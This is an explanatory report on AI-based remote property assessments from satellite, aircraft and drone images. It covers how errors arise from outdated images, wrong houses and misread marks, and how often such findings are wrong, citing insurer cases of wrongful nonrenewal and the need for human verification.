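# Human verification of AI-based remote property assessments before adverse decisions

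## What is a remote property assessment, and what can follow from one?

A remote property assessment is a judgement about a property's features or condition made from satellite, aircraft or drone images, without a visit. Insurers, tax offices and building authorities make these assessments, often using software to analyse the images, and act on the results. In March 2025, an insurer told Alaina Callahan, who lives outside Houston, that she needed a new roof to keep her cover. Her roof was five years old and in good condition, according to *Insurance companies using aerial imagery to determine if they'll renew home coverage*, a report for the American public radio network NPR (McGlinchy, 2025). Callahan asked for the aerial photographs behind the demand but says she never saw them.

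A finding is one statement that a remote assessment produces, such as "roof worn" or "undeclared pool". Software often also turns the image into a condition score, which is a number or grade for the roof or the whole property. A decision rule can act on that score directly, for instance by declining every property whose roof falls below a certain grade. An adverse decision is any decision against the owner that rests on a finding. The question is whether a person should check the finding before the decision takes effect, and whether that person has to visit the house.

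### Who takes the images and who scores them

Regulators tend to treat satellite, aircraft and drone images alike. The Maine Bureau of Insurance, for example, defines "aerial imagery" as visual data from satellites, aircraft, drones or other aerial platforms. But these images differ considerably in how much detail they show. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across on the ground. Pixels are commonly 5 to 15 centimetres across in images from survey aircraft, and a centimetre or less in images from a drone hovering over one roof. On an ordinary American asphalt roof, the visible part of each shingle tab measures roughly 30 by 13 centimetres. That area covers less than half a pixel in a satellite image, about seven pixels in an aerial photograph at 7.5 centimetres, and several hundred in a close drone picture. All three kinds of image clearly show pools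 and overhanging trees, but not all of them clearly show a cracked shingle.

Survey companies typically photograph large cities at least once a year, some cities several times, and the countryside less often. Satellites pass far more frequently, but cloud cover and the price of new images limit what insurers have on file. An image can therefore predate a repair, and outdated images are only one of several reasons a finding can be wrong.

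Insurers sometimes fly their own drones but often get their images from technology firms or the Geospatial Insurance Consortium, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the consumer group United Policyholders relayed in *More insurance companies using drones to inspect homes evaluate storm damage*. Drones may play a smaller part than owners suppose. For *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* (2025), KUT News asked five insurers about drones. Only Travelers answered the question, and it denied using them when writing policies. State Farm had told the state that it does not survey properties by drone either. A homeowner near Galveston who demanded State Farm's "drone pictures" was probably asking about a photograph taken from an aeroplane or a satellite.

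Specialist firms produce the scores. CAPE Analytics obtains aerial photographs for insurers and uses AI to rate each roof by the damage it detects. Nearmap flies its own aircraft and also sells an AI model; Rupawala and Zawacki (2025), analysts at S&P Global Market Intelligence, found a Connecticut filing that describes a training set of more than 1.7 million examples. So one company may take the picture and another may grade it, while the owner deals only with the insurer.

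### Who acts on the findings, and how often

Insurers use images at three points in the life of a policy, according to Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026). At application, an underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure a property and on what terms) can confirm the building's footprint, the number of storeys and any outbuildings. At renewal, a newer image may show a new pool, a new shed or accumulating debris. After a storm, staff compare images from before and after, send adjusters to the worst-hit streets first, and sometimes settle or question a claim without a visit. McGlinchy describes storm assessment from the air as long-standing industry practice and the use of images to decide renewals as relatively new.

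Scores can also affect premiums, so an assessment can count against an owner even if it produces no finding. Rupawala and Zawacki report that some Allstate subsidiaries set premiums partly by roof condition and the percentage of tree overhang. Indiana's regulators objected that an owner could pay more simply because trees hid the roof from the camera.

Tax offices look for undeclared features that raise a property's taxable value, such as a pool or an extension. Building authorities look for structures built without permission. Both mostly want to know whether something is there, whereas insurers more often want to know its condition, which is harder to judge from above.

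The fullest regulatory figures on insurers' use of AI are several years old. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the American state regulators, surveyed 194 larger home insurers for its *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (2023). Of these, 47% used AI in underwriting and 54% in claims. Roof data and defects identified in images were among the most frequent inputs to the underwriting models. About half of those models were used for automation, and the rest supported or augmented a human decision. Automated underwriting was therefore ordinary practice before the current generation of AI, though the survey covered underwriting models of every kind and doesn't show what share of roof findings go unchecked.

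Later evidence is patchier but points the same way. KUT News calculated from state data that insurers using CAPE's technology hold at least 20% of the Texas home insurance market. The North Carolina Department of Insurance is aware of insurers "frequently relying on aerial imagery" for decisions such as nonrenewal. Vermont's regulator issued a bulletin on the same practice, *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers*, in August 2026. In a Nearmap survey reported by Claims Journal (2024), 90% of insurers used aeroplane or drone images, but only 18% used AI-derived insights. Nearmap sells both, so the figures need some caution, but the gap is believable because many insurers may still have an employee look at the images.

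Homeowners are often unaware that insurers assess properties from aerial images. In an Insurance Research Council survey, *Insurance Applications of Aerial Imagery*, 60% of homeowners knew of the practice. When Travelers emailed Tracy Gartenmann of Austin two grainy overhead photographs and a warning about her trees in January 2025, she thought the message was a scam.

### What an owner can lose

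After an unfavourable assessment, an insurer can refuse an application, charge more, or reduce the cover, for example by paying only the depreciated value of an old roof. It can also end an existing policy, either during the term (cancellation) or when the term expires (nonrenewal). State laws such as those of Massachusetts and Connecticut limit cancellation to a few grounds once a policy has run for 60 days, so insurers tend to act on an ageing roof at renewal.

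Nonrenewal rates in 2024 were about two to three times those of 2018, at between 11.7 and 25.1 per 1,000 policies depending on the region, according to Czajkowski and Harms (2026) in *Examining Homeowner Property Insurance Market Dynamics*. Foster (2026), in *Home insurers declined to renew 2,019,799 homeowners policies in 2024*, cites a figure from the same study of 852,908 cancellations during the term, well under half the number of nonrenewals. *In 2025, Utah had US’ highest home insurance nonrenewal rate* (KUNC, 2026) puts Utah's 2025 rate at roughly 4.5%, up from 1.73% a year earlier. These figures cover all causes, including insurers' retreat from areas prone to wildfire and hail. The data that Czajkowski and Harms analysed don't include reasons, so we can't tell from them how many of the two million nonrenewals began with a photograph.

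Many cases begin with a demand that the owner repair a defect within a set time, called a cure period, before the adverse decision takes effect. Gartenmann had two months. She paid a landscaping company $3,000 to prune the trees and sent in photographs of the result. Travelers agreed to renew her policy a few days before it was due to expire.

Some adverse decisions are easier to undo than others. A higher premium, a tax reassessment or a fine is the easiest to correct, because the insurer or authority can refund the money. But the owner has to notice the mistake first, and almost none of the insurers that answered the NAIC's question about disclosure told customers more about the data they used than the law requires.

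An insurer can easily withdraw a nonrenewal before the policy expires, but the harm is much harder to repair afterwards. In 2023 Nationwide dropped an Austin homeowner over a roof in "poor condition" that was only a year old. The homeowner learned of the lapse when the mortgage lender sent a bill for $156 for a month of cover it had bought on the owner's behalf, as lenders may. By the time Nationwide admitted its mistake, two months after the complaint, the homeowner had gone to another insurer. The loss could have been greater. Lender-bought policies usually cost more and cover less, and if the house had burned down that month, Nationwide could not have restored the missing cover by admitting its mistake later. Owners who cannot find a new insurer may end up with a state's insurer of last resort or, in states like Utah that have none, with "surplus lines" policies, which are exempt from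 many of the rules for ordinary cover. Some owners without a mortgage go uninsured. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *The Truth about Your Roof* (2024) tells owners that neither the contract nor state law provides a formal appeal against nonrenewal, though they may send the insurer their evidence.

A wrongly denied claim falls somewhere in between, because the insurer can still pay late, but by then rain may have come through a hole in the roof, or the owner may have patched it and covered the evidence. *As insurers inspect home damage with drones, one state seeks limits* (Rahim, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's insurance commissioner has been pushing for limits on aerial images after growing complaints about denied claims as well as lost policies.

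The steps owners take to comply are the hardest consequences to reverse. An owner cannot get back a felled tree or an extension demolished under an order. A new roof cost $17,631 on average in 2025, according to *The State of America's Roofs* by Verisk, a data vendor, and an owner who buys one because of a mistaken finding has no obvious way to recover the money. The mistake will probably never come to light, because the old shingles will have been thrown away. The Galveston homeowner avoided this by first calling a roofing company, which found that the roof needed only a thorough scrub. State Farm renewed the policy after the state got involved.

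### Three ways for a person to check

"Human review" varies widely in thoroughness. In a desk review, a person checks the image or the file without visiting the property. This is quick and inexpensive, and it will catch a shadow that the software mistook for a hole, provided that the reviewer tests the software's answer. People tend to accept a machine's output unchecked, a tendency known as automation bias. A desk review also carries over any errors in the file. In the Austin case, a Nationwide employee had looked at the wrong roof report. New Hampshire's regulator found a complaint in which the picture showed a different house (Leader's Edge, 2025). Fresh material, such as a newer image, a roofer's invoice or the owner's own pictures, helps a reviewer far more than a second look at the same photograph.

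During an on-site inspection, an inspector on the ground can confirm that it is the right house, see how close the branches are, tell a pool from a blue tarpaulin, and assess the roof slopes that face the street. The inspector may not be able to see the rear slopes and can rarely see a flat roof.

For those, somebody has to inspect the roof itself, by climbing up or flying a drone over it during the visit. (Drone images that an insurer buys from a supplier are still remote. North Carolina's regulator received several complaints after one insurer based nonrenewals on purchased drone images that were unclear.) Climbing gives the closest look but has the most drawbacks. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told McGlinchy that such inspections are invasive and potentially hazardous.

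In a manual that an insurer filed in Texas in 2024, CAPE presents its roof rating as a low-cost alternative to inspection but concedes that a drive-by or on-site inspection typically gives more detail on minor defects and is certain to reflect the roof's current condition. The manual seems to describe an older version of the product that was still in use at the time. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurance Companies Evaluate Roof Risk* (2026) says that insurers typically use aerial imagery as a screening tool and may follow it with a physical inspection if questions arise. In Callahan's case, the screening result led directly to a letter.

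### Counting right and wrong findings

Arguments about how much checking is enough rely on a few terms from statistics. Suppose an insurer uses software to assess ten houses, two of which have worn roofs. The software flags one of the worn roofs and two sound ones. The two sound roofs it flagged are false positives, because it reported defects that aren't there. The other worn roof is a false negative, because the software missed a real defect.

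| Measure | Meaning | In the ten houses |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all assessed properties that truly have the defect | 2 of 10 |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly defective properties that the assessment flags | 1 of 2 |
| Specificity | Share of sound properties that it leaves unflagged | 6 of 8 |
| Precision | Share of flagged properties for which the finding is true | 1 of 3 |

The measure that matters to an owner who receives a letter is precision, the share of letters that are correct. Here the software correctly cleared three-quarters of the good roofs, but two out of three letters were wrong because good roofs outnumbered bad ones by four to one.

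All of these figures require ground truth, the reference answer used to score a finding, which ideally comes from an on-site inspection. They also depend on what the finding claims. The Galveston roof may well have had dark patches, but it did not need replacing. If a company scores its software on whether it correctly reports dark patches, but acts on its claim that a roof needs replacing, the company will report a lower error rate than its customers experience.

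The overturn rate is the share of checked findings that the check shows to be wrong. If an inspector visits all three flagged houses and judges them correctly, the rate is two in three, which is one minus the precision. If the insurer checks only when an owner objects, the rate depends on who objects. One of the two owners with sound roofs may object and win, while the other pays for a new roof and the error isn't counted.

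## How does an image become a finding, and where do errors enter?

Getting from a photograph to a decision letter takes about seven steps. A survey company takes the image and corrects its geometry, and a data firm matches it to an address. Software outlines the roof, labels what is on it and combines the labels into a condition score. The insurer compares the score with its rules and records a reason. Firms divide the work differently, and a single neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules) may do several steps at once. Early mistakes are the hardest to notice later because a reviewer can carefully check the score and the rule without noticing that the image shows the wrong house.

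### Taking the image

The camera produces an array of pixels, along with the date, the time and its own position. No AI is involved yet. The typical error at this stage is that the picture was accurate when taken, but the house has changed since.

The best-known examples come from Nichole Brink, a former Farmers Insurance agent in Michigan quoted in Jean Eaglesham's Wall Street Journal article *Insurers Are Spying on Your Home From the Sky* (2024). Brink said that Farmers dropped some customers because of images two or three years old, and that one customer lost cover over a brand new roof. *Residential property insurance images* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeats the point about old images without mentioning that it rests on one former agent's account. Brink was well placed to see the notices, but she had quit over the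 practice and is hardly neutral. A Farmers spokesman told Eaglesham that customers have at least 60 days to correct inaccuracies or show that they have dealt with a problem.

The exact timing of an image can matter as much as its age. The committee also describes a San Francisco woman whose insurer sent a nonrenewal notice because an aerial photo showed water pooling on her roof. The photo was taken immediately after a rainstorm. (The committee credits the case to Megan Fan Munce's October 2024 reporting in the San Francisco Chronicle.) Roofers generally worry about water still standing about two days after rain, because it suggests a sagging surface or a blocked drain. A single photo can't show how long the water stayed. The woman hired a roofer, who confirmed that the roof was in good condition, but the insurer still refused to renew.

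Light and foliage also change through the year. CAPE Analytics' *Roof Condition Rating Version 5* advertises more consistent results as images and seasons change, which suggests that earlier versions sometimes gave an unchanged roof different grades in different images.

### Matching the image to the house

Aerial photographs have perspective, so anything tall appears to lean away from the point directly beneath the camera. Software uses the camera's position and a model of ground heights to turn the photo into an orthoimage, in which every pixel has a map position as if seen from straight above. This step is mostly geometry and needs no training labels. GreyB, a patent research firm, lists such corrections among the steps in a US patent on grading property condition from aerial images.

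The correction is often incomplete. If the height model covers the ground but not the buildings, a roof at height *h*, seen at an angle θ from the vertical, stays out of place by *h* × tan θ. For a roof six metres up and an angle of 20 degrees, that is about 2.2 metres. Where houses stand close together, this is enough to make one owner's eaves appear to cross another's boundary.

The software must also find the right building. It receives an address and returns a point on the map, then a land parcel, then one or more roofs. Some address databases estimate the point from the house number, placing number 50 halfway along a block that runs from 1 to 99, and the estimate can fall on the neighboring property. Even with the correct parcel, it may be unclear which structures belong to which insured property. A presentation for actuaries by CAPE Analytics (2021) describes structures that contain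 several insured properties, as in a terrace, and single insured properties with several structures. Brink's home is an example of the second case, and Farmers flagged it for a branch that overhung her barn.

The typical error at this step is using a picture of the wrong house. The California committee, again citing Munce, reports that a Monterey County resident received a nonrenewal notice based on images of the neighbour's property. The insurer eventually resolved the case. The San Francisco Standard's *Roof wars* describes a similar case in Santa Cruz, where Sarah Burdick received a photo of her neighbour's roof. Neither account explains whether the software matched the wrong building or an employee attached the wrong file.

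In the Austin case, the wrong report led Nationwide to complain of discolouration that might indicate algae. The company later told the state that the correct report would have required no action. KUT News could not establish whether the wrong report showed an older picture of the same house or a different house. In either case, the software may have graded the roof in the image correctly.

### Outlining the roof

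A segmentation model then receives a tile of the orthoimage and assigns a class to every pixel, such as roof, tree, grass or water. Other software turns the blocks of roof pixels into a polygon. The claims in the patent document *Roof Age Determination Using AI Models* cover both kinds of output, as well as a polygon for a single section of a roof. Developers train these models on images in which people have traced or coloured in the objects. The outline is practically the whole finding for a pool or an extension, but for a roof it determines which pixels the next model processes.

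A misclassified shadow can become a finding of tree overhang. A simple way to measure overhang is to lay the tree outline over the roof outline and divide the shared area by the area of the roof. If the model classes shaded pixels as tree, the calculation produces an overhang that doesn't exist. Even a tree well away from the house can cause this error, because with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, a 12-metre tree casts a shadow that reaches almost 11 metres at the height of a three-metre eave. Brink described a case of this kind, in which part of an image that Farmers said showed tree limbs turned out to be shadows. It is not known whether software or an employee mistook them for branches.

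Real branches cause the opposite problem by hiding the roof. CAPE's model can return "unknown" when trees or shadows obscure too much of the roof, and the company says version 5 does this less often. That is an improvement if the additional grades are right, but it also means the model now grades some roofs it would previously have left to a person.

### Labelling wear and damage

The next model receives the pixels inside the outline and returns labels such as staining, patching or missing shingles, often with a confidence value for each. Nearmap attaches separate confidence values to ponding, rust, staining, structural damage and repairs. Image models can also return embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a picture and can feed directly into a pricing model, as described in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026). The individual numbers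 may have no meaning anyone can name, so an owner would have nothing specific to dispute.

The training labels come largely from people looking at photographs. NVIDIA's *Visualize Risk* reports that CAPE analysed and tagged hundreds of thousands of images to train its models, and quotes CAPE's chief executive as saying that this labelling "creates the ground truth we use to train our algorithms". "Ground truth" is commonly used this way in machine learning, but these labels record how a roof looks in an image, not what an inspector would find on site. A patent application that CAPE Analytics filed in June 2025 describes a model trained on subjective labels to produce an "objective score for a subjective characteristic". The score is objective in the sense that the model applies the same standard to every house, but that standard still comes from people's opinions of images.

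General-purpose AI models can grade a roof without such specialist training. An early experiment, *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* (2024), asked an OpenAI model to assess risk from pictures of two roofs. The model rated the roof with missing and curling shingles as high risk and the intact one as low to moderate, noting for the intact roof that a complete assessment would require an on-site inspection. Two pictures can't establish accuracy, and the model is now several generations old, but a complete assessment still requires an on-site inspection.

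The typical error at this step is to treat a surface mark as decay. Dark streaks on asphalt shingles usually come from algae and do little harm. Thick moss is more serious because it holds water and can lift shingle edges. Some marks don't indicate age. CAPE Analytics' *The Definitive Guide to Roof Condition for Property Insurers* explains that flat membrane roofs often look discoloured right after a roofing job because dirt has collected on them, and says the company adjusted its latest model to rate them more accurately.

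Karen and Tony Hoover's case is the best documented. Liberty Mutual had insured their San Francisco house for nearly 50 years when it sent a nonrenewal letter citing moss, mildew, algae and mould. According to ABC 17's *‘Mold, algae’*, which carries an investigation by the reporter Stephanie Sierra, a roofer who inspected the roof found no growth of any kind and expected it to last another 20 years. Karen Hoover said the insurer's aerial pictures showed no discoloration either. The couple appealed and heard nothing for three weeks. Liberty Mutual reissued the policy within an hour of the reporter's follow-up questions.

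The San Francisco Standard interviewed more than 25 owners with similar notices. Adam Tow asked four contractors to look at a roof that Liberty Mutual had rated "poor/major condition(s)", and all four found it in good shape. These owners came forward because they had a complaint, and contractors may earn money from the dispute, so the interviews can't show how common the mistake is. But the four contractors' opinion is more credible because they gave up the chance to sell Tow a new roof.

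A correct label can also mislead. CSAA, another insurer, dropped a Modesto woman named Van Kuren because of debris beside her house. She told CBS News that the final phase of her renovation was under way there (*Modesto woman's home insurance dropped after drone view reveals clutter*). The debris came from work to improve the house, but a model trained to detect debris has no label for that. Van Kuren said CSAA gave her no opportunity to clear the debris.

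Blier-Wong says that insurers handling injury claims should specify whether a variable means a symptom that the claimant reported or a diagnosis that a doctor confirmed. Roof assessments need the same distinction between a symptom, such as "dark streaks", and a diagnosis, such as "deteriorating". Verisk's *Mastering the Many Aspects of Roof Condition with Multisource Data* makes a similar point, that such details may give underwriters either direct evidence of damage or only potential indicators of it.

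### Turning labels into a score

A scoring model takes the list of labels and returns a single grade or number. CAPE uses five grades, from Severe to Excellent. Nearmap's score runs from 0, for a roof with severe defects, to 100, for one with no visible defects. Nearmap's *Roof Spotlight Index (RSI) in Roof Assessment* lists eleven detections that lower the score, including missing shingles, exposed decking, tarpaulins, ponding, staining and loose debris. Each has its own weight, and a tarpaulin counts for more than debris. Tree overhang doesn't affect the score, so an insurer concerned about it needs a separate rule.

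Weighted sums can produce odd rankings. Suppose, using invented weights, that a score starts at 100 and loses 40 times the share of the roof that is stained, 20 times the share under debris, and 600 times the share with missing shingles. A sound roof that is 80% stained, with leaves over 30% of it, loses 38 points and scores 62. A roof with no stains but with shingles missing from 5% of its surface scores 70, although it is much more likely to let in rain. A sensible developer would adjust the weights to avoid this result, but with any single-number score, some very different roofs will score the same.

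When a property has several buildings, Nearmap's older Roof Condition product takes the area of each roof into account, so a large, neglected barn could presumably lower the grade of a well-kept house.

Developers can choose the weights by judgement or fit them to past insurance claims. The case for fitting them to claims is fairly strong. CAPE Analytics' *CAPE Roof Condition Rating* draws on more than 20 million records of insured properties and 700,000 claims. For wind damage, the loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums collected) was four times as high for Severe roofs as for Excellent ones. CAPE sells the rating, but a gap of that size in so many records is unlikely to be due to chance. The grades separate groups of roofs with higher losses from groups with lower losses, but they don't establish that any particular Severe roof leaks or needs replacing.

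The confidence value that accompanies a score is also easy to misunderstand. Nearmap gives it as a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the system's certainty about its assessment of the image. If the image is a sharp photograph of the neighbour's roof, the system could therefore give the property a bad score with a confidence of 0.95.

### Choosing a threshold

The insurer now applies a rule to the score. CAPE Analytics (2026) recommends in a brochure that insurers send homes in good condition straight through underwriting and direct staff and inspections towards those with significant hazards. The company claims that targeted inspections raise the "action rate" (roughly, the share of inspections that lead the insurer to act) without a bigger budget. Nobody looks closely at the homes that go straight through, so false negatives among them tend to stay hidden until someone files a claim.

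The number of owners an insurer contacts depends on which roof grades it acts on. According to CAPE, about 21% of American roofs are Severe or Poor, so an insurer that acted on both grades would contact roughly one policyholder in five.

No threshold can reduce both kinds of error at once unless the model improves. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 roofs are worn and 900 are sound. The model gives low scores to most of the worn roofs and some of the sound ones.

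| Insurer flags roofs scoring below | Worn roofs flagged (of 100) | Sound roofs flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 40 | 75 | 54 | 58% |
| 50 | 85 | 135 | 39% |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 catches 25 more worn roofs but flags 117 more sound ones. At 50, most of the letters go to owners of sound roofs, even though the model is the same. The insurer pays for the worn roofs it misses, while owners bear much of the cost of the false alarms. This gives an insurer some reason to prefer the higher threshold, and more reason if it wants fewer policies in a region.

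Some rules require little proof from an image. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance tells owners that insurers' guidelines can exclude a roof for its age, a significant amount of moss or too many overhanging trees. According to Insurance Business' *California insurers tighten roof coverage rules*, Farmers' guidelines may limit coverage of asphalt roofs older than 15 years to their depreciated value. One of Lemonade's companies doesn't cover homes with flat roofs, so an owner can't change that decision by sending photographs showing that the roof is sound.

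Roof age is a rough guide. When CAPE compared roof age with hail losses, it found the highest loss ratios among roofs only 6 to 10 years old. Cindy Picos of Auburn, California, lost her coverage because CSAA said its images showed that her roof had "lived its life expectancy". Eaglesham reports that Picos paid for an independent inspection, which found that the roof had another ten years of life, but CSAA declined to reconsider.

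### Writing the reason

Finally, someone has to explain the decision to the owner. Vendors now supply reason codes with their scores, and CAPE's codes include tarps, ponding, patching, streaking and missing or peeling material. An underwriter or a letter template then turns the code into a sentence, which requires a list of standard phrases but no training labels.

The typical error is to give a reason that is vaguer than the finding or claims more than the finding does. Evan Phillippe of Alameda received a letter from Liberty Mutual that cited "algae/mildew/mold/moss". The San Francisco Standard found that Maria Badin of San Diego, who is suing the company, had received an identical notice. The phrase covers four growths with different consequences and includes no location on the roof. Karen Whittaker Crowe of Oakland received a notice with no details.

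A vague reason makes the error hard to correct. When Kira Harvath's insurance broker advised her to photograph her repairs, she asked how she could prove that she had removed mould that had never existed. Other owners pay for the work, as Tim Beloney did when he spent $4,000 resurfacing a roof less than two years old. Liberty Mutual had told him it had drone images of the damage, but he said the pictures it sent were obviously satellite images taken from far away.

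### What a better model can and cannot fix

The remedy for an error depends on whether the image was wrong or out of date, a person or the AI system misread it, or the reading was correct but the image didn't show what mattered.

| What went wrong | Case | Who made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated image | Old photographs at Farmers | Unknown |
| Wrong or outdated image | Neighbours' houses in Monterey County and Santa Cruz | Unknown |
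| Wrong or outdated image | One-year-old roof in Austin | A Nationwide employee |
| Image misread | Shadows taken for branches at Farmers | Unknown |
| Image misread | Growth on the Hoovers' roof | Unknown, though Liberty Mutual says a person reviews every case |
| Image doesn't show what matters | Rainwater on a San Francisco roof | Unknown |
| Image doesn't show what matters | Remaining life of Picos's roof | Unknown, though CSAA says employees review its images |
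| Image doesn't show what matters | Debris from Van Kuren's renovation | Unknown |

Only Nationwide has said who made the mistake, and it was a person. The California committee suspects that AI "with minimal human oversight" makes matters worse, which is plausible, but none of these reports establishes that software misread a picture. If Liberty Mutual and CSAA describe their procedures accurately, an employee looked at the Hoovers' and Picos' roofs and let the findings stand. The cases show that wrong findings reach owners, but not whether machines or people produce more of them.

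A better model helps when the image is right and the answer is visible in it. It can learn to tell shadows from branches, or a dirty new membrane from a worn one, and so flag fewer sound roofs at any given threshold. A sharper picture can also help. Anne Kohler, a licensed drone photographer, flew low over the roof of a couple whose insurer had just dropped them, and sent off the photos. Their broker replied within the hour to reinstate the policy. But a model that learns from people's opinions of photographs can at best reproduce those opinions consistently, including any shared habit of treating streaks as decay.

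Reading an image more accurately does not help if it shows the wrong house or is out of date. Checking the address, the outline and the date can catch these errors, as can getting a newer image if the owner reports a repair. Other records can also help. LexisNexis combines aerial images with city permit data, which might show that a roof is newer than its photograph. Verisk's *Roof Underwriting Report* (2023) includes an indicator of changes in a roof's condition, but it can only register a change once there is a later image.

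Some roof defects don't show in an overhead photograph. The deck, the layer of boards beneath the roof covering, can rot under shingles that look fine. Flashing, the metral strips that seal the joints around chimneys and walls, often fails in gaps too small to see from an aeroplane. A leak may show only as a damp patch in the attic. Inspectors often supplement visual observation with thermal imaging, or use physical and destructive tests, according to *TileNet* (2026), a paper on inspecting flat roofs by drone. Better image analysis can't detect a defect that leaves no evidence in the image. The missing evidence can also make a score too favourable, when a roof looks tidy but is failing underneath.

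A serious objection to this argument is that a model trained on inspection reports or claims might learn which surface patterns usually go with rotten decks. Such a model would be valuable, and CAPE's wind figures suggest that the surface does carry this kind of information. An insurer might add that it needs to know only that roofs like this one cost more, whether or not this particular roof leaks. That is a reasonable basis for setting a price or deciding where to send an inspector. But it is a claim about a group of similar roofs, and the letters in these cases said that a particular roof had moss on it or had reached the end of its life. An owner can disprove that claim, or clean the roof, and still belong to the costly group. If membership of that group is the real reason for a nonrenewal, the insurer should say so in the letter.

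## How often are automated property assessments wrong?

The error rate depends on the finding. When software identifies houses destroyed by wildfire, its results match those of inspectors on the ground about 86 to 96% of the time. When it classifies roof material, its results match those of people who looked at the same kind of image about 90% of the time. But there seems to be no public error rate, measured against on-site inspections, for the finding that an ordinary roof is too worn to insure, which was the basis for the letters to Callahan, Picos and the Hoovers.

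*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 datasets for training damage-assessment software, the largest covering 850,736 buildings. In all 11, the damage labels come from the images themselves, so software tested against them is marked correct when it repeats the labellers' mistakes.

### Pools, panels and buildings

Detecting objects should be the easiest case, because the software only has to establish whether something is there. An early example, *Roofpedia* (2020), mapped solar panels and planted roofs in 17 cities and judged its level of false positives acceptable. That standard suits city-wide statistics, where a false detection can offset a missed panel. A tax office assesses owners individually, so an error against one owner can't offset an error in favour of another. France's tax office, which uses software to look for undeclared pools, has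 published its own figures.

Small and hidden structures are harder to detect. Microsoft has released a large free set of building outlines, which its software drew from aerial and satellite images. Trivedi, al Rawaf and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Wildfire Damage Assessment with Aerial Thermal Remote Sensing and AI*, used it for Los Angeles because it looked more complete there than the alternatives. But they had generally found that it captured small or obscured structures, such as mobile homes and outbuildings, less well than other sets did.

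Image resolution also affects how often assessments are wrong. Manzini and colleagues compared the labels people gave to the same building outlines in satellite and drone images. People used the label for "no obvious building here" about a third more often with the satellite images. A pool is large and usually blue, so it should be easier to identify in a low-resolution image than a shed under a tree.

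### Roof material and age

Tingzon, Cowan and Chrzanowski (2023), in *Fusing VHR Post-disaster Aerial Imagery and LiDAR Data for Roof Classification*, trained models on aerial photographs and laser height measurements from Dominica and Saint Lucia. They labelled 8,345 buildings by eye from the images and kept a quarter of them for testing. The best models had F1 scores of 92% for roof material and 93% for roof shape. An F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and is high only if both are high.

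The material classes were broad: healthy metal, irregular metal, concrete, blue tarpaulin and unfinished roofs. Most of these are easier to tell apart than a worn asphalt roof and a dirty one. The reference labels again came from images, so the scores measure how well the software reproduces a careful person's reading of a photograph.

Building permits are a more independent reference. *Roof Age Determination for the Automated Site-Selection of Rooftop Solar* (2020) covers about 230 commercial and industrial buildings in Southern California, with one satellite image a year from 2012 to 2018. The researchers used software to estimate whether and when each roof was replaced, then compared the results with Los Angeles building permits. The software detected replacements with 87.2% accuracy, and its estimate of the year was off by 0.68 years on average. However, about 180 of the 230 buildings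 had received a new roof in that period. If the test buildings had the same mix, a program that labeled every roof as replaced would have been about 78% accurate.

Without images, insurers would have to rely more on what owners tell them, which is often wrong too. CAPE Analytics cites a finding by BuildFax, a seller of permit data, that as many as two-thirds of owners' estimates understate the roof's age by more than five years.

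### Roof condition

*TileNet* presents the most detailed published test of software that assesses roof condition, using photographs of flat roofs taken by a nearby drone. The software cuts each photograph into small tiles and classifies each tile as defective or not. It classified 94.4% of the test tiles correctly, compared with 89.2% and 79.8% for two older image networks.

The 5.6% error rate is for individual image tiles, but an owner cares about the whole roof. Each drone photograph in the study yields 36 tiles. If mistakes fell on tiles at random, only about one photograph in eight would have none. Mistakes probably cluster in the difficult photographs, so the real share of photographs without mistakes should be higher. Even so, an insurer that acted on a single flagged tile could be wrong about far more than 5.6% of sound roofs.

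The reference labels also came from the photographs. One annotator, who had worked for five years as an administrator at a roofing company, labelled every tile and asked the company's experts about the ambiguous ones. With only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed. All the roofs had the same type of bitumen membrane, and the paper makes no claim about other types. According to the paper, a healthy membrane still damp from rain looks much like one where a fault keeps the water standing. The San Francisco owner whose insurer photographed her roof after a rainstorm had this problem.

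Asphalt shingles cover 80% of American roofs, according to Verisk's *U.S. Roof Claims Costs Reached Over $30 Billion in 2024*. Insurers commonly grade them from aeroplane photographs, which show much less detail than drone photographs. A public test of this grading would need roofers or inspectors to examine a sample of the same roofs soon after the flight. Any large insurer could pay for such a test.

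### Fire damage, checked on the ground

The best comparisons with field inspections come from the Palisades and Eaton fires, which burned parts of Los Angeles County in January 2025. LA County's *Damage Inspectors Bring Urgently Needed Info to Public* (2025) describes how inspectors from the county and CAL FIRE, the state fire service, then went from structure to structure. They examined each accessible building from all sides and classified it as no damage, affected (under 10% damaged), minor (10 to 25%), major (26 to 50%) or destroyed (over 50%). *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026) reports that the Palisades records cover 12,081 classified structures and that the fire destroyed 56.3% of the residential ones.

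Three groups have compared these records with different kinds of image. Trivedi and colleagues used heat images that an aircraft took while the fires were burning. Ward-Baranyay, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *AVIRIS-3 Rapid Response to January 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires*, looked for char and ash with an airborne spectrometer, which splits light into hundreds of narrow bands. ICEYE, which sells radar satellite data to insurers and governments, scored its own maps in its *Briefing for the Los Angeles Wildfires in 2025*.

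| Study | Fire | Buildings | What the software had to decide | Agreement with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues | Eaton | 8,677 | Significant damage or not | 93.9% |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Palisades | 5,752 | Significant damage or not | 90.5% |
| Ward-Baranyay and colleagues | Eaton | 14,924 | Destroyed or undamaged | 86.3% |
| ICEYE | Eaton | 10,199 | Destroyed or not | 96% |
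| ICEYE | Palisades | 8,360 | Destroyed or not | 94% |

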